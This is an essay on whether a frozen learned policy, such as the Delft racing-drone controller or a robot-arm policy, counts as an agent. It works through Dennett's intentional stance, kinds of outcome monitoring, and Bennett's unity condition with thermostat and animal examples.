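# When a learned policy counts as an agent: the intentional stance, goals and monitoring

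## What is being asked about a system that only follows a learned rule

A learned policy is a rule, acquired through training, that determines what a system does next based on what it observes. Racing drones, robot arms and game-playing programs use such rules, and often stop learning before they are put to work. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common approach in robotics of learning a policy in simulation and then putting it on the physical machine. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the trained system is an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals. Part of the disagreement concerns the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. Another part concerns the role of checking results. A system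 that follows its rule without ever comparing the result with anything seems to lack something that people and many animals have.

In April 2025, a drone running software from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A very small neural network, with three layers of 64 units each, steers the drone. It takes in 24 numbers, including the drone's position, velocity and tilt relative to the gate ahead and the position of the gate after that, and outputs a command for each of the four motors 500 times a second. The network was trained entirely in a simulator, and its connection strengths do not change during flight.

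In this section, "the controller" means only that network. Other software on board works out where the drone is from the camera and motion sensors. When the controller's commands take the drone through a gate at close to 100 km/h, is the controller acting, or merely responding to its inputs?

### Policy, learning, agent, goal

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. In the simplest case, a policy is a function π that maps each situation s to an action a, written a = π(s). For the controller, s is the list of 24 numbers and a is the list of four.

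Learning, in this sense, is a lasting change in π caused by feedback. The controller's commands can also change from one instant to the next because s changes, but this is not learning, since π stays the same. A frozen policy is one whose π no longer changes during use.

"Agent" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from a being with the capacity to act, then reports that the standard view in philosophy ties acting to intentions and reasons. Simple organisms may not meet that standard. Barandiaran and colleagues set a much lower one in 2009, when they described a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. Their full account also requires a metabolism that keeps the thing going, which rules out every existing machine, but most people who ask about AI systems drop that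 requirement. Reinforcement learning researchers call whatever is being trained an "agent", but that convention doesn't settle whether the controller is one, since it is no longer being trained.

Another question is what it takes to have a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the idea that an agent's activity can succeed or fail by some standard. A glacier pushes rocks about but can't fail, because there is nothing it is supposed to achieve. A heart can fail, yet nobody thinks a heart is an agent, so having a goal must require more than having a function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proposes a simpler account, the "reward hypothesis", which treats all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal.

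The brisk answer may not help here. In the Delft simulator, the reward at each moment added bonuses for getting closer to the next gate and for passing it, and subtracted penalties for spinning too fast, crossing off-centre, losing sight of the gate, jerking the motors and crashing. The training procedure used this reward to adjust the network, but the reward is not among the network's 24 inputs, and the network does not use it in a race. The engineering facts are therefore consistent with saying either that the controller has the goal of getting round the track quickly, or that its trainers had that goal and training produced the controller.

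### Four things "monitoring" can mean

Monitoring results can mean several different abilities, and the controller has one of them. The claim that it does not monitor its results is a natural reason to think it merely responds, but it does not distinguish between these abilities.

The policy has state feedback, which means that after each action it receives information about the new situation and uses it to choose the next action. If the drone drifts left, the policy's inputs change, and two thousandths of a second later the motor commands change too. A machine that played back a recorded list of motor commands would lack this feedback and would probably hit the first gate.

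Outcome monitoring requires more, because the system must compare what an action brought about with what was expected or wanted. When the comparison registers a mismatch that the system can use, it amounts to error detection. The controller outputs motor commands but doesn't predict their effects. This simple network also carries nothing over from one step to the next, so it has no earlier expectation to compare with the new inputs. No part of it represents the last command as having gone wrong, and it receives the drone's position relative to the gate as one more fact about the situation. The distinction is not sharp, though, since someone could argue that a distance from where the drone ought to be is already an error signal.

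A robot arm can fail at a task when nothing compares the motion its policy commanded with the motion that happened. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, hung a hidden load of 35 newtons on a simulated arm while it carried a box to a basket. The frozen policy had state feedback from a camera throughout, but it sent the same commands as it had without the load, and the box fell short. They then added a separate program that makes this comparison after every short batch of movements. If the arm moved only half as far as commanded, the program scales up the next commands. Across five policies and eleven hidden physical changes of this sort, the program raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9% without changing the policies.

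That last detail makes it unclear where the system ends. The comparing program sits outside the policy, so whether the arm monitors its outcomes depends on whether the program counts as part of it. The Delft drone has the same ambiguity. Its position-estimating software constantly compares the accelerations its sensors report with those predicted by a model of the drone, and when the gap grows too large, it uses the prediction instead of the sensor reading. One of the team's networks crashed in two of four flights without this correction and finished all three flights with it. The drone as a whole therefore detects errors, at least in its sensors, but the controller does not. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on a prior choice of reference frame, including where one draws the system's boundary. Even without accepting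 that general thesis, one has to specify which system is meant before one can say whether it monitors its outcomes.

Novelty detection is different again, and means registering that the present situation is unlike those the system trained on. A new situation can be harmless. On the Delft drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds strayed from the simulator's standard model, at times beyond a 30% band around it, but the drone kept flying. Nothing in its controller marked those moments as unusual. Novelty did matter in a race among four autonomous drones, when the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because its software could not detect other drones.

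Unusual internal activity in a learned policy is a clue that it will fail, but an unreliable one. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested programs that watch a robot and try to warn of failure before it happens. One method gave each run a novelty score based only on how far the policy's internal activity was from its activity in earlier successful runs. They measured how often a failing run scored higher than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. The method reached 0.805 on one set of simulated tasks, the best of the main methods compared, but only 0.629 on another.

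The last question is whether the system learns from the result, so that success or failure changes the rule it follows next time. A system can detect errors without learning from them. The usual failure monitor for robots, for example, is frozen, so it keeps raising alarms without getting better at it. Jadhav and colleagues let a monitor adjust its final layer after each run, using only whether the run had succeeded. On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, after an unannounced change of task or policy version, the frozen monitor scored 0.536 and the learning one 0.656. The policies did not learn from the outcomes in either case.

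The controller doesn't learn from results either. If it had clipped a gate on the first day of the competition, it would have issued the same commands in the same circumstances on the second. The Delft team made its fastest network by retraining an earlier one, but the team did this in the simulator.

The controller has state feedback but lacks outcome monitoring, novelty detection and learning from results. Anyone who denies that it is an agent "because it does not monitor its results" needs to say which of these three missing abilities matters, because they differ greatly in what they require. Detecting that a command fell short takes one comparison. Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar takes some record of what was familiar, and learning takes a way to change the rule.

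### Three kinds of answer

One family of answers, of which Dennett's intentional stance is the best known, looks for agency in predictable patterns of behaviour. On this view, if treating a thing as having a goal lets an observer predict it well, then it has the goal in the only sense that matters, whatever goes on inside. This test rules out more than its critics sometimes allow, because some attributions predict badly. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an earlier drone that also beat human champions. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift's policy had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time regardless. An observer who supposed that Swift wanted to win would wrongly predict caution when it was ahead. Supposing that it wanted a fast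 time would give better predictions. The standard worry is that the test is too easy to pass. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent.

A second family of accounts requires a system to have particular internal states or mechanisms. Most defenders of the standard philosophical theory hold that talk of beliefs and desires is appropriate only if the system really contains states with the right content and those states cause its behaviour. Writers on AI propose less demanding mechanisms. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as essential. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) would withhold the word from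 purely reactive systems and from those that keep no state between interactions, which would seem to exclude the controller. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If the drone's wires were crossed so that every motor command had the opposite effect, the controller would carry on as before. A frozen policy is therefore generally not an agent by their definition, although the policy together with the process that trained it is one. With so many candidate mechanisms, it is difficult for any of these accounts to explain why its own is the one that matters.

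On a historical view, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. A frozen policy may still be an agent because its actions trace back to the right sort of learning. Butlin defends a version of this view on which the learning must have been sensitive to what actions make possible later. This would explain where the controller's goal comes from, as it heads for the gates because doing so was rewarded in training. A strange consequence is that two networks with identical connection strengths, flying identical laps, could differ in whether they are agents, if one learned by racing in the simulator and the other came about by chance. Butlin accepts that sort of result, but those who think agency ought to make a difference to what a thing can do now will find it hard to believe.

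The question may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades systems on three scales, for how they generate actions, how they model outcomes, and how they adapt. The scale for generating actions runs from merely reactive systems, through those that keep track of a state, to those that act on flexible knowledge and beliefs. On such a scheme the controller could have a low degree of agency rather than none, and a system might move up one scale without moving up another.

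Minimal agency concerns what a system does and how, not whether the system is conscious. Finding that a three-layer network flying a drone is a minimal agent would leave open whether it has any experiences. Barandiaran and colleagues ascribe minimal agency to bacteria, and their account does not even require a bacterium to represent its goal.

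## A chess program and a lectern: how attributing goals predicts behaviour

Dennett (1971) wrote in *Intentional Systems* that someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move in three ways, which he called stances.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a machine's behaviour from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could trace the electrical energy from each keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply, but a computer has far too many components for anyone to do this in practice. People take this stance towards a computer mainly when it breaks down. For example, someone who predicts that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in is taking the physical stance.

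Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that each part does its job. With the chess program's instructions, they can work out the machine's reply, provided nothing malfunctions. Similarly, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, as Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* (1981). If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the parts can no longer be assumed to work, and only physics will help predict what the clock does.

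Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict by following the instructions. An opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules, the aims of the game and the program's information about the position, and expect the program to play it. This approach, the intentional stance, is riskier than the physical and design stances because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good.

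All three stances apply to the same machine, and a person can switch between them at will. Dennett advised taking the intentional stance when playing against the program, the design stance when rewriting it and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

### The procedure, on a chessboard

Dennett later gave the procedure for the intentional stance in a form that applies to anything:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
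2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

The intentional stance depends mostly on working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person in a crowded room normally knows where the door is but not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although both facts are in plain view. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose. Attributing desires starts with the obvious ones. In people these include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and in a chess program they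 are checkmating the opponent, winning pieces and defending its own.

A trap that beginners learn early shows how useful it is to attribute goals to a chess program when predicting its moves. White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the program, playing Black, does the same. White brings a bishop to c4, the program brings a knight to c6, and White moves the queen to h5. The queen and bishop now both attack the pawn at f7, next to the black king. If the program doesn't respond to the threat, the queen will take that pawn and give checkmate.

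The program has 28 legal moves. It ought to believe that the pieces are where they are and that White threatens mate. It ought to want, first, not to lose the game at once and, second, not to give away material. Twenty of the 28 moves allow the checkmate. Of the other eight, two put the black queen where White can take it for nothing, one gives away a pawn and one exposes the king. The remaining four are queen to e7, queen to f6, pawn to g6 and knight to h6.

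The procedure rules out 24 moves by assuming only that the program plays chess reasonably well, without any facts about how it works. It doesn't determine which of the remaining four the program will choose. Dennett estimated that a typical position offers very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

He thought the same coarseness was a strength outside chess, because a prediction that leaves out the details stays correct when many of them change. Nobody can predict a politician's exact words in a speech, but one can be very confident that the politician will side with the unions on a particular vote.

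Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals can fail in several ways. The predictor may be wrong about what the system knows or what its goals are, the goals may not single out a best move, or the predictor may be the weaker player. The last problem is now the usual one in chess. An amateur usually can't predict a modern program's next move, because that would require playing as well as the program does, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win. So attributing a goal to a system can help predict the outcome even when it is little help in predicting the next step.

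### Why the lectern does not count

The strategy works on a surprising range of things. Dennett's examples include birds, fish, spiders and clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. He also describes apple trees as cautious about concluding that it is spring, and recalls an electrician explaining that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett thought that sorting the things that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did would never end, so he asked instead whether the strategy fails altogether on anything.

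Dennett's test case was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all else to remain there, then as a rational agent it would stay put, which is what it does. If accurate prediction is all it takes, then everything is an intentional system, his term for a thing whose behaviour the strategy predicts.

Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing a belief and a desire to it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we picked the belief and the desire to fit.

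If the lectern wanted to be at the centre of the world, it ought to make some effort to get back after being pushed into a corner. It stays in the corner, so anyone defending the attribution has to add that the lectern now believes the corner is the centre. The same defence would work wherever the lectern ended up, so the attribution never rules anything out. Attributing goals to Kenton and colleagues' rock, which happens to block a pipe, fails in the same way. With the chess program, the beliefs and desires came before the move, and they ruled out 24 moves it could have made.

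Dennett's full definition sets a higher bar than this answer does. An intentional system is one whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". He gives no threshold. Lightning presumably scores very low, since about the only goal we can attribute to it is reaching the ground, whereas every move a chess program makes is a new test of the strategy. It seems best to treat being an intentional system as a matter of degree, with the lectern at zero.

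### The Martians

The reason for excluding the lectern is awkward because it depends on what the observer already knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely gains nothing by attributing beliefs to it. A sufficiently clever observer might say the same about a chess program, or even about people.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They know days in advance where the stock market will close, without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. They see us the way engineers see thermostats. If being a believer depends on whether the intentional stance helps the observer, then we are not believers from the Martians' point of view, and we count as having minds only because other people can't predict us as the Martians do.

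Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone and how the vocal cords will vibrate. The broker, or countless other people, could have placed that order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. If the Martians do not see that these are all ways of placing the same order, they have missed a pattern in the world.

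He then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human who both overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. To a Martian who knew only physics, the human's prediction would look like magic.

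Dennett's Martians could correctly calculate what would have happened if the stockbroker had dialled with the other hand, or under any other variation, but they would have no reason to group those cases together. The dinner guest example is a stronger reply than the stockbroker example to a critic who calls such grouping a convenience for creatures who can't do the physics. The human's short inference would have worked with different traffic, a different route and a different wine shop. That reliability across physically different journeys is a fact about the caller, and it would remain a fact if no human were there to use the inference. Dennett also noticed that a Martian who enters a contest is already treating its opponent as someone with beliefs and a wish to win.

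Dennett's later defence of the view, in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), centres on the idea of a real pattern. According to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025), data contain a pattern in Dennett's sense if they are compressible, which roughly means that they can be described in less space than a list of every detail would take. For example, "They are bringing the boss to dinner" is a very short description of a very large number of particle motions.

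### What is optional and what is not

Dennett's position is easy to misstate, partly because he changed its emphasis. In his 1971 paper, he held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. He said that one can predict a chess computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them, and he called the decision to ascribe them pragmatic. Readers took this to mean that whether something has a mind depends on the observer. In *True Believers*, Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited that reading, and rejected it. He argued that anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts a system's behaviour is an objective fact about that system. On his view, really having beliefs is just being a system for which the stance yields many reliable predictions.

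Kaufmann and colleagues' racing drone did not slow down when it was safely ahead, so the goal of a fast time predicts its flight better than the goal of winning. That is a matter of fact, even though people can disagree about whether it is worth attributing a goal to the drone at all, much as they can disagree about whether to bring an umbrella.

Dennett called this a milder sort of realism. He denied the stronger realist view that there is always a fact about exactly what a person believes, even when we can't discover it by taking the intentional stance. When people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, two interpretations may predict their behaviour about equally well, and better than any other. In that case no further fact determines which is correct, though it is an objective fact that the two are tied.

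### What if the system isn't rational?

Everything so far assumes that the system is rational, and people often are not. This is Stich's main complaint in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011; first published 1981). An ideally rational system believes whatever follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. If beliefs are what the stance attributes to such a system, it makes no sense to say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he miscalculated, or because he forgot about the asteroid he could see through the window. Yet people explain one another's mistakes this way every day.

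Dennett wrote in 1971 that when a prediction about someone fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had different priorities, and only then question the person's rationality. Stich thought this was plainly wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him too little change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich out of two cents.

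The chess trap raises the same difficulty. Beginners playing Black often move the king's knight to f6 to attack the white queen, and they lose on the next move. Anyone who has taught children chess would predict this, but the four-step procedure rules the move out because it is one of the 20 that allow checkmate. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett gives the similar example of a player who will forget about your knight as soon as you move your queen. He put these predictions down to loose generalisations about human frailty, and thought that with rigorous support they would become predictions from the design stance or the physical stance.

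Stich finds two replies to the objection in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. In the hard line, Dennett keeps the ideal and argues that real believers are never far from it, because evolution would have eliminated creatures with mostly false beliefs. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating something, and then treats all similar food as poisonous, will have many false beliefs and still do very well.

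The soft line starts by assuming that a system is ideally rational, then adjusts for its particular failings. Dennett was at first reluctant to adopt it, comparing it to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than some fixed number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people constantly correct their attributions by experience, but insisted that these corrections rest on a framework of rationality. *True Believers* takes much the same approach, starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require.

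Stich prefers the soft line to the hard one, though he thinks both fail, and the soft line may well be enough for predicting machines. An opponent who notices that a program overlooks threats from far across the board can keep attributing the goal of winning to it and allow for the blind spot. But as Dennett himself pointed out in 1971, every allowance makes the predictions more cumbersome, and after enough of them the predictor has stopped assuming rationality and is working from the design stance. This could happen quickly with a trained policy. We know the usual human mistakes from making them ourselves, but a network's mistakes may be unlike any person's, and the predictor then has to allow for each one separately.

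Stich has another objection, one that adjusting the standard of rationality will not meet. Dennett conceded that it would upset our views about believers to discover that some "people" were puppets controlled remotely by Martians. But the stance would predict the puppets' behaviour exactly as well as before. Stich concludes that the ordinary idea of belief, at least where responsibility is at stake, concerns what goes on inside the believer. In his own account, beliefs are internal states that help to cause behaviour.

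The puppets resemble a frozen policy in that their goals might seem to belong to somebody else, but the Martians are still controlling the puppets, whereas nobody steers the Delft drone's controller during a race. Even so, Dennett's concession about the puppets damages his position, because it suggests that even he cared about more than how well the stance predicts. His partial answer is that a system's internal organisation matters in practice, because only a richly organised system could be predictable in so many ways. He illustrated this by imagining a thermostat that gains more and more senses and skills.

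### A robot vacuum cleaner and the two halves of the stance

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, distinguishes the intentional stance's assumption that a system has beliefs and desires from its assumption that the system acts rationally on them.

In Datteri's example, a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on and the robot turns towards the kitchen, where its charging dock is. An observer may say that it wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in the kitchen. The observer can't predict anything from these attributions alone, without an assumption about how the belief and the desire lead to movement. One such assumption is that the robot is rational. Another is that whenever this robot wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Someone who relies only on this regularity is using mental words without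 taking the intentional stance.

That regularity looks very much like a policy, except that it takes a belief and a desire as inputs instead of a situation. Predictions from the regularity and from an assumption of rationality agree as long as the robot heads for its dock. Suppose someone has left a bin partly in the way. An observer who assumes rationality expects the robot to go round it. An observer who relies only on the regularity can predict that the robot will turn towards the kitchen, but not how it will respond to the bin. The assumption of rationality is useful in situations that nobody listed in advance, but these are also the situations in which it is most likely to be wrong about a machine.

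One can also use a goal to predict a system's behaviour without implying that the system has beliefs or desires. Datteri describes a method from psychology called rational analysis, in which one specifies a system's goal, surroundings and limitations, and then predicts whatever behaviour would be optimal. In this sense, one can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within some range of temperatures. Readers who are reluctant to speak of a drone's beliefs may be more comfortable with this form of goal attribution.

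Datteri argues that researchers who study how people see robots have mostly tested only the first half. In the most developed questionnaire, people see photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub in 34 invented scenarios and move a slider between two descriptions of each. In one scenario, iCub leans towards another card player's hand while that player is looking away, and the descriptions are that it was trying to cheat or that it lost its balance for a moment. Researchers may learn from the answers whether someone is willing to describe the robot in mental terms, but not whether that person expects it to cheat in a sensible way, which is what matters for predicting what it will do next.

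Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-old babies a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle to reach a point. A second group saw the ball take the same path with no obstacle in its way, so the detour was pointless from the start. When the obstacle was taken away, babies in the first group were more surprised to see the ball follow the same curve than to see it go straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected the ball to reach its goal efficiently, not merely to repeat its earlier path.

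In that experiment, "rational" means only taking the shortest path that avoids obstacles. Dennett never gave a general definition. In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (Dennett, 1981), his reply to Stich, he wrote, "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say" (quoted in Datteri). He only ruled out defining it as perfect logical consistency or as believing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

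In chess, the rules and the aim of the game supply a standard for what counts as rational. A kitchen robot comes with no such standard, so two observers could both take the intentional stance but predict different behaviour because they apply different standards. This complicates Dennett's claim that the stance's success is an objective fact, since it can be one only after somebody has said what counts as rational.

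### Predicting a system that only executes a policy

None of the four steps requires knowing how a system produces its behaviour. As Dennett explained in 1971, an intentional prediction doesn't depend on any particular account of the system's design, so its success can't show that any such account is correct. He later imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same responses as Ruth's by a quite different method. As Stich reports the example, Sally may differ from Mary in her response times and mistakes, but ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots predicts their actions equally well.

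Monitoring is another internal difference of this kind. One chess program might check after every exchange whether the game is going as it expected, while another only takes in the board and outputs a move. If they play the same moves, the intentional stance applies equally to both. A system that only executes a policy can therefore have goals, in Dennett's sense, without monitoring outcomes, detecting errors or novelty, or being able to learn.

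Lacking these abilities matters only when it changes what the system does. Dennett describes a mouse that has learned, for a food reward, to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the bar is then moved an inch further away, a mouse that had learned only a series of movements would poke at empty air. Dennett expects the mouse to take a fifth step, because it wants the food. A frozen policy with state feedback, such as the distance to the bar, could also take the fifth step without detecting that four steps had fallen short.

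Attributing a goal is less successful at predicting the simulated robot arm that Zhang and colleagues loaded with a hidden weight. An observer who attributed the goal of getting the box into the basket to the arm's policy would have expected it to compensate for the weight, but it did not. The policy lacked a comparison between the commanded and the actual movement, and this showed up from the intentional stance as a false prediction. Without the weight, the observer would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

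## A thermostat: correcting errors with almost no mind to attribute

The loaded robot arm missed the basket because nothing in its policy compared the movement it commanded with the one that followed. A household thermostat does little besides compare. It repeatedly measures the room's temperature, compares it with a set point someone has chosen, and switches the boiler on or off to reduce the difference. If detecting errors were enough to make a system an agent, a thermostat would be one, but hardly anyone thinks it is.

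In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that keeps a room at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. If e is the set point minus the temperature, the boiler comes on at e = 2, goes off at e = −2, and stays as it was in between. At 68 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 66 or 70.

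Engineers call this negative feedback, because the effect of the device's output comes back as an input and opposes the original change. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the change, so a thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a warm room until the boiler reached its limit.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that loops of this kind are the key to purpose. The paper drew on wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow, who had been trying to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. Engineers had long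 used negative feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats, but the claim that one analysis covers machines, animals and people was new.

In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought the definition still excluded some machines. A clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final condition. A gun has a use, but someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does behave purposefully, because it uses signals from the ship to correct the error that remains at each moment. They concluded that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, although they allowed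 that a snake's strike is probably too fast to receive any once it has begun.

Their proposal removed the old objection that explaining things by their goals seems to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A homing torpedo turns left because of where it and the ship are at that moment, so the later explosion doesn't have to cause the turn.

Feedback can also make errors larger. Suppose a machine chasing a moving light overshoots badly. It then receives a stronger signal to turn the other way, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues found this strikingly similar to what happens in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The machine still detects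 every error but doesn't detect that its corrections are making the errors larger, whereas the patient can presumably see this and could put the glass down.

The feedback view still has defenders. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. By this account, a thermostat controls the reading at its sensor, so if someone holds a candle under it in a freezing room, it will keep the boiler off.

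### Whose goal is it?

One reason for refusing to call a thermostat an agent is that the goal seems to belong to the person who set the dial. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) used the same idea to explain why people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle argued that we naturally describe tools as if they had purposes because they are extensions of our own, and that such descriptions prove nothing.

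Searle was attacking the claim, which he found in the AI literature, that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts like "humans have beliefs and thermostats don't", and that a theory that implies otherwise is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument, but added that if "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then minds are everywhere, and the theory can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. That is a good reason to want a dividing line, but it doesn't show where to draw it. It also concerns beliefs, which a minimal agent may not need.

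The point about borrowed purposes applies more directly to agency, but it can't fully explain why a thermostat might not be an agent. A night watchman guards a warehouse because somebody else wants it guarded, and is still an agent. If the thermostat isn't one, the reason must be partly how it pursues the goal it was given.

### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argued that a thermostat does too little to justify attributing beliefs and desires to it. He asked why anyone should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. His answer was that explanations by belief and desire group together episodes that chemistry would never group. He also considered two other answers. One is that nobody needs a justification, since people may look at things however they like. Bennett thought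 that Dennett often sounded as if he believed this, and that it would allow people to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats. The other is that we often don't know the chemistry, but this makes talk of beliefs and desires only a stopgap.

He turned this answer into a requirement he called the unity condition, which says that an explanation by beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unites a set of episodes that no single mechanical rule covers. A mechanical rule here links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement.

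Bennett concluded that it is false, though perhaps stimulating for philosophers, to say of a thermostat that "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees". This is because "its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70" covers the same episodes without mentioning a goal.

His next example is a water animal. Whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, C, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. An observer may suspect that it is trying to get food, but doesn't need that idea to predict when or how it will move, because the rule about C covers every episode.

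An animal may get its food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. No one smell or sound is present every time, and no one movement follows. But on each occasion the animal can do something that will bring it food, and it does so. The notion of getting food lets an observer connect these otherwise unrelated episodes and predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow", without knowing which muscles it will use.

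Whether a set of inputs counts as one kind depends on the animal's senses, not ours. An animal might seem to recognise fear in others from many different signs, but if it is detecting the same smell each time, a single rule covers its behaviour. Bennett (1990) explained in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that the variety also has to be in the inputs. An animal that gives one unvarying warning call in response to many different clues to a predator meets this condition. No animal could respond to one unvarying smell by running, climbing or digging, whichever would get it food, because it would have no way of picking the right action.

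### Two kinds of error

The description of the versatile animal so far fits only an animal that is never wrong about food, so Bennett loosened it. Each occasion need only be similar, as far as the animal can tell, to occasions when it really could get food. The animal need only move in a way that would probably bring food if this were such an occasion.

Bennett illustrates the problem of error with an animal that catches flies and sometimes catches a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have correctly judged that it was catching something small and dark. His solution is to look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence it was after a fly and made a mistake.

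If a candle is burning under a thermostat, one can say that the thermostat is wrong about the room or that it is right about the air around its sensor. It does nothing else that could favour one description over the other. It detects errors in the sense that it responds to a gap between a reading and a setting, but nothing in its behaviour shows that it can be mistaken. When people say that an agent must be able to detect its errors, they often mean mistakes, and a feedback loop can work without making any.

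### Objections, and an animal that cannot learn

The philosopher Donald Davidson took the unity condition to mean that a creature could stop counting as having beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anybody knows about it. His test therefore avoids the worry that Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern depends on the observer's ignorance.

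Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, objected that the condition denies beliefs and desires to any creature that has only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepted this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. He imagined people learning that a simple mechanism links a fly's position to the flick of a chameleon's tongue, and thought they would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" This is weak evidence, because some people would say the same about any complete mechanical explanation, including one of their own behaviour.

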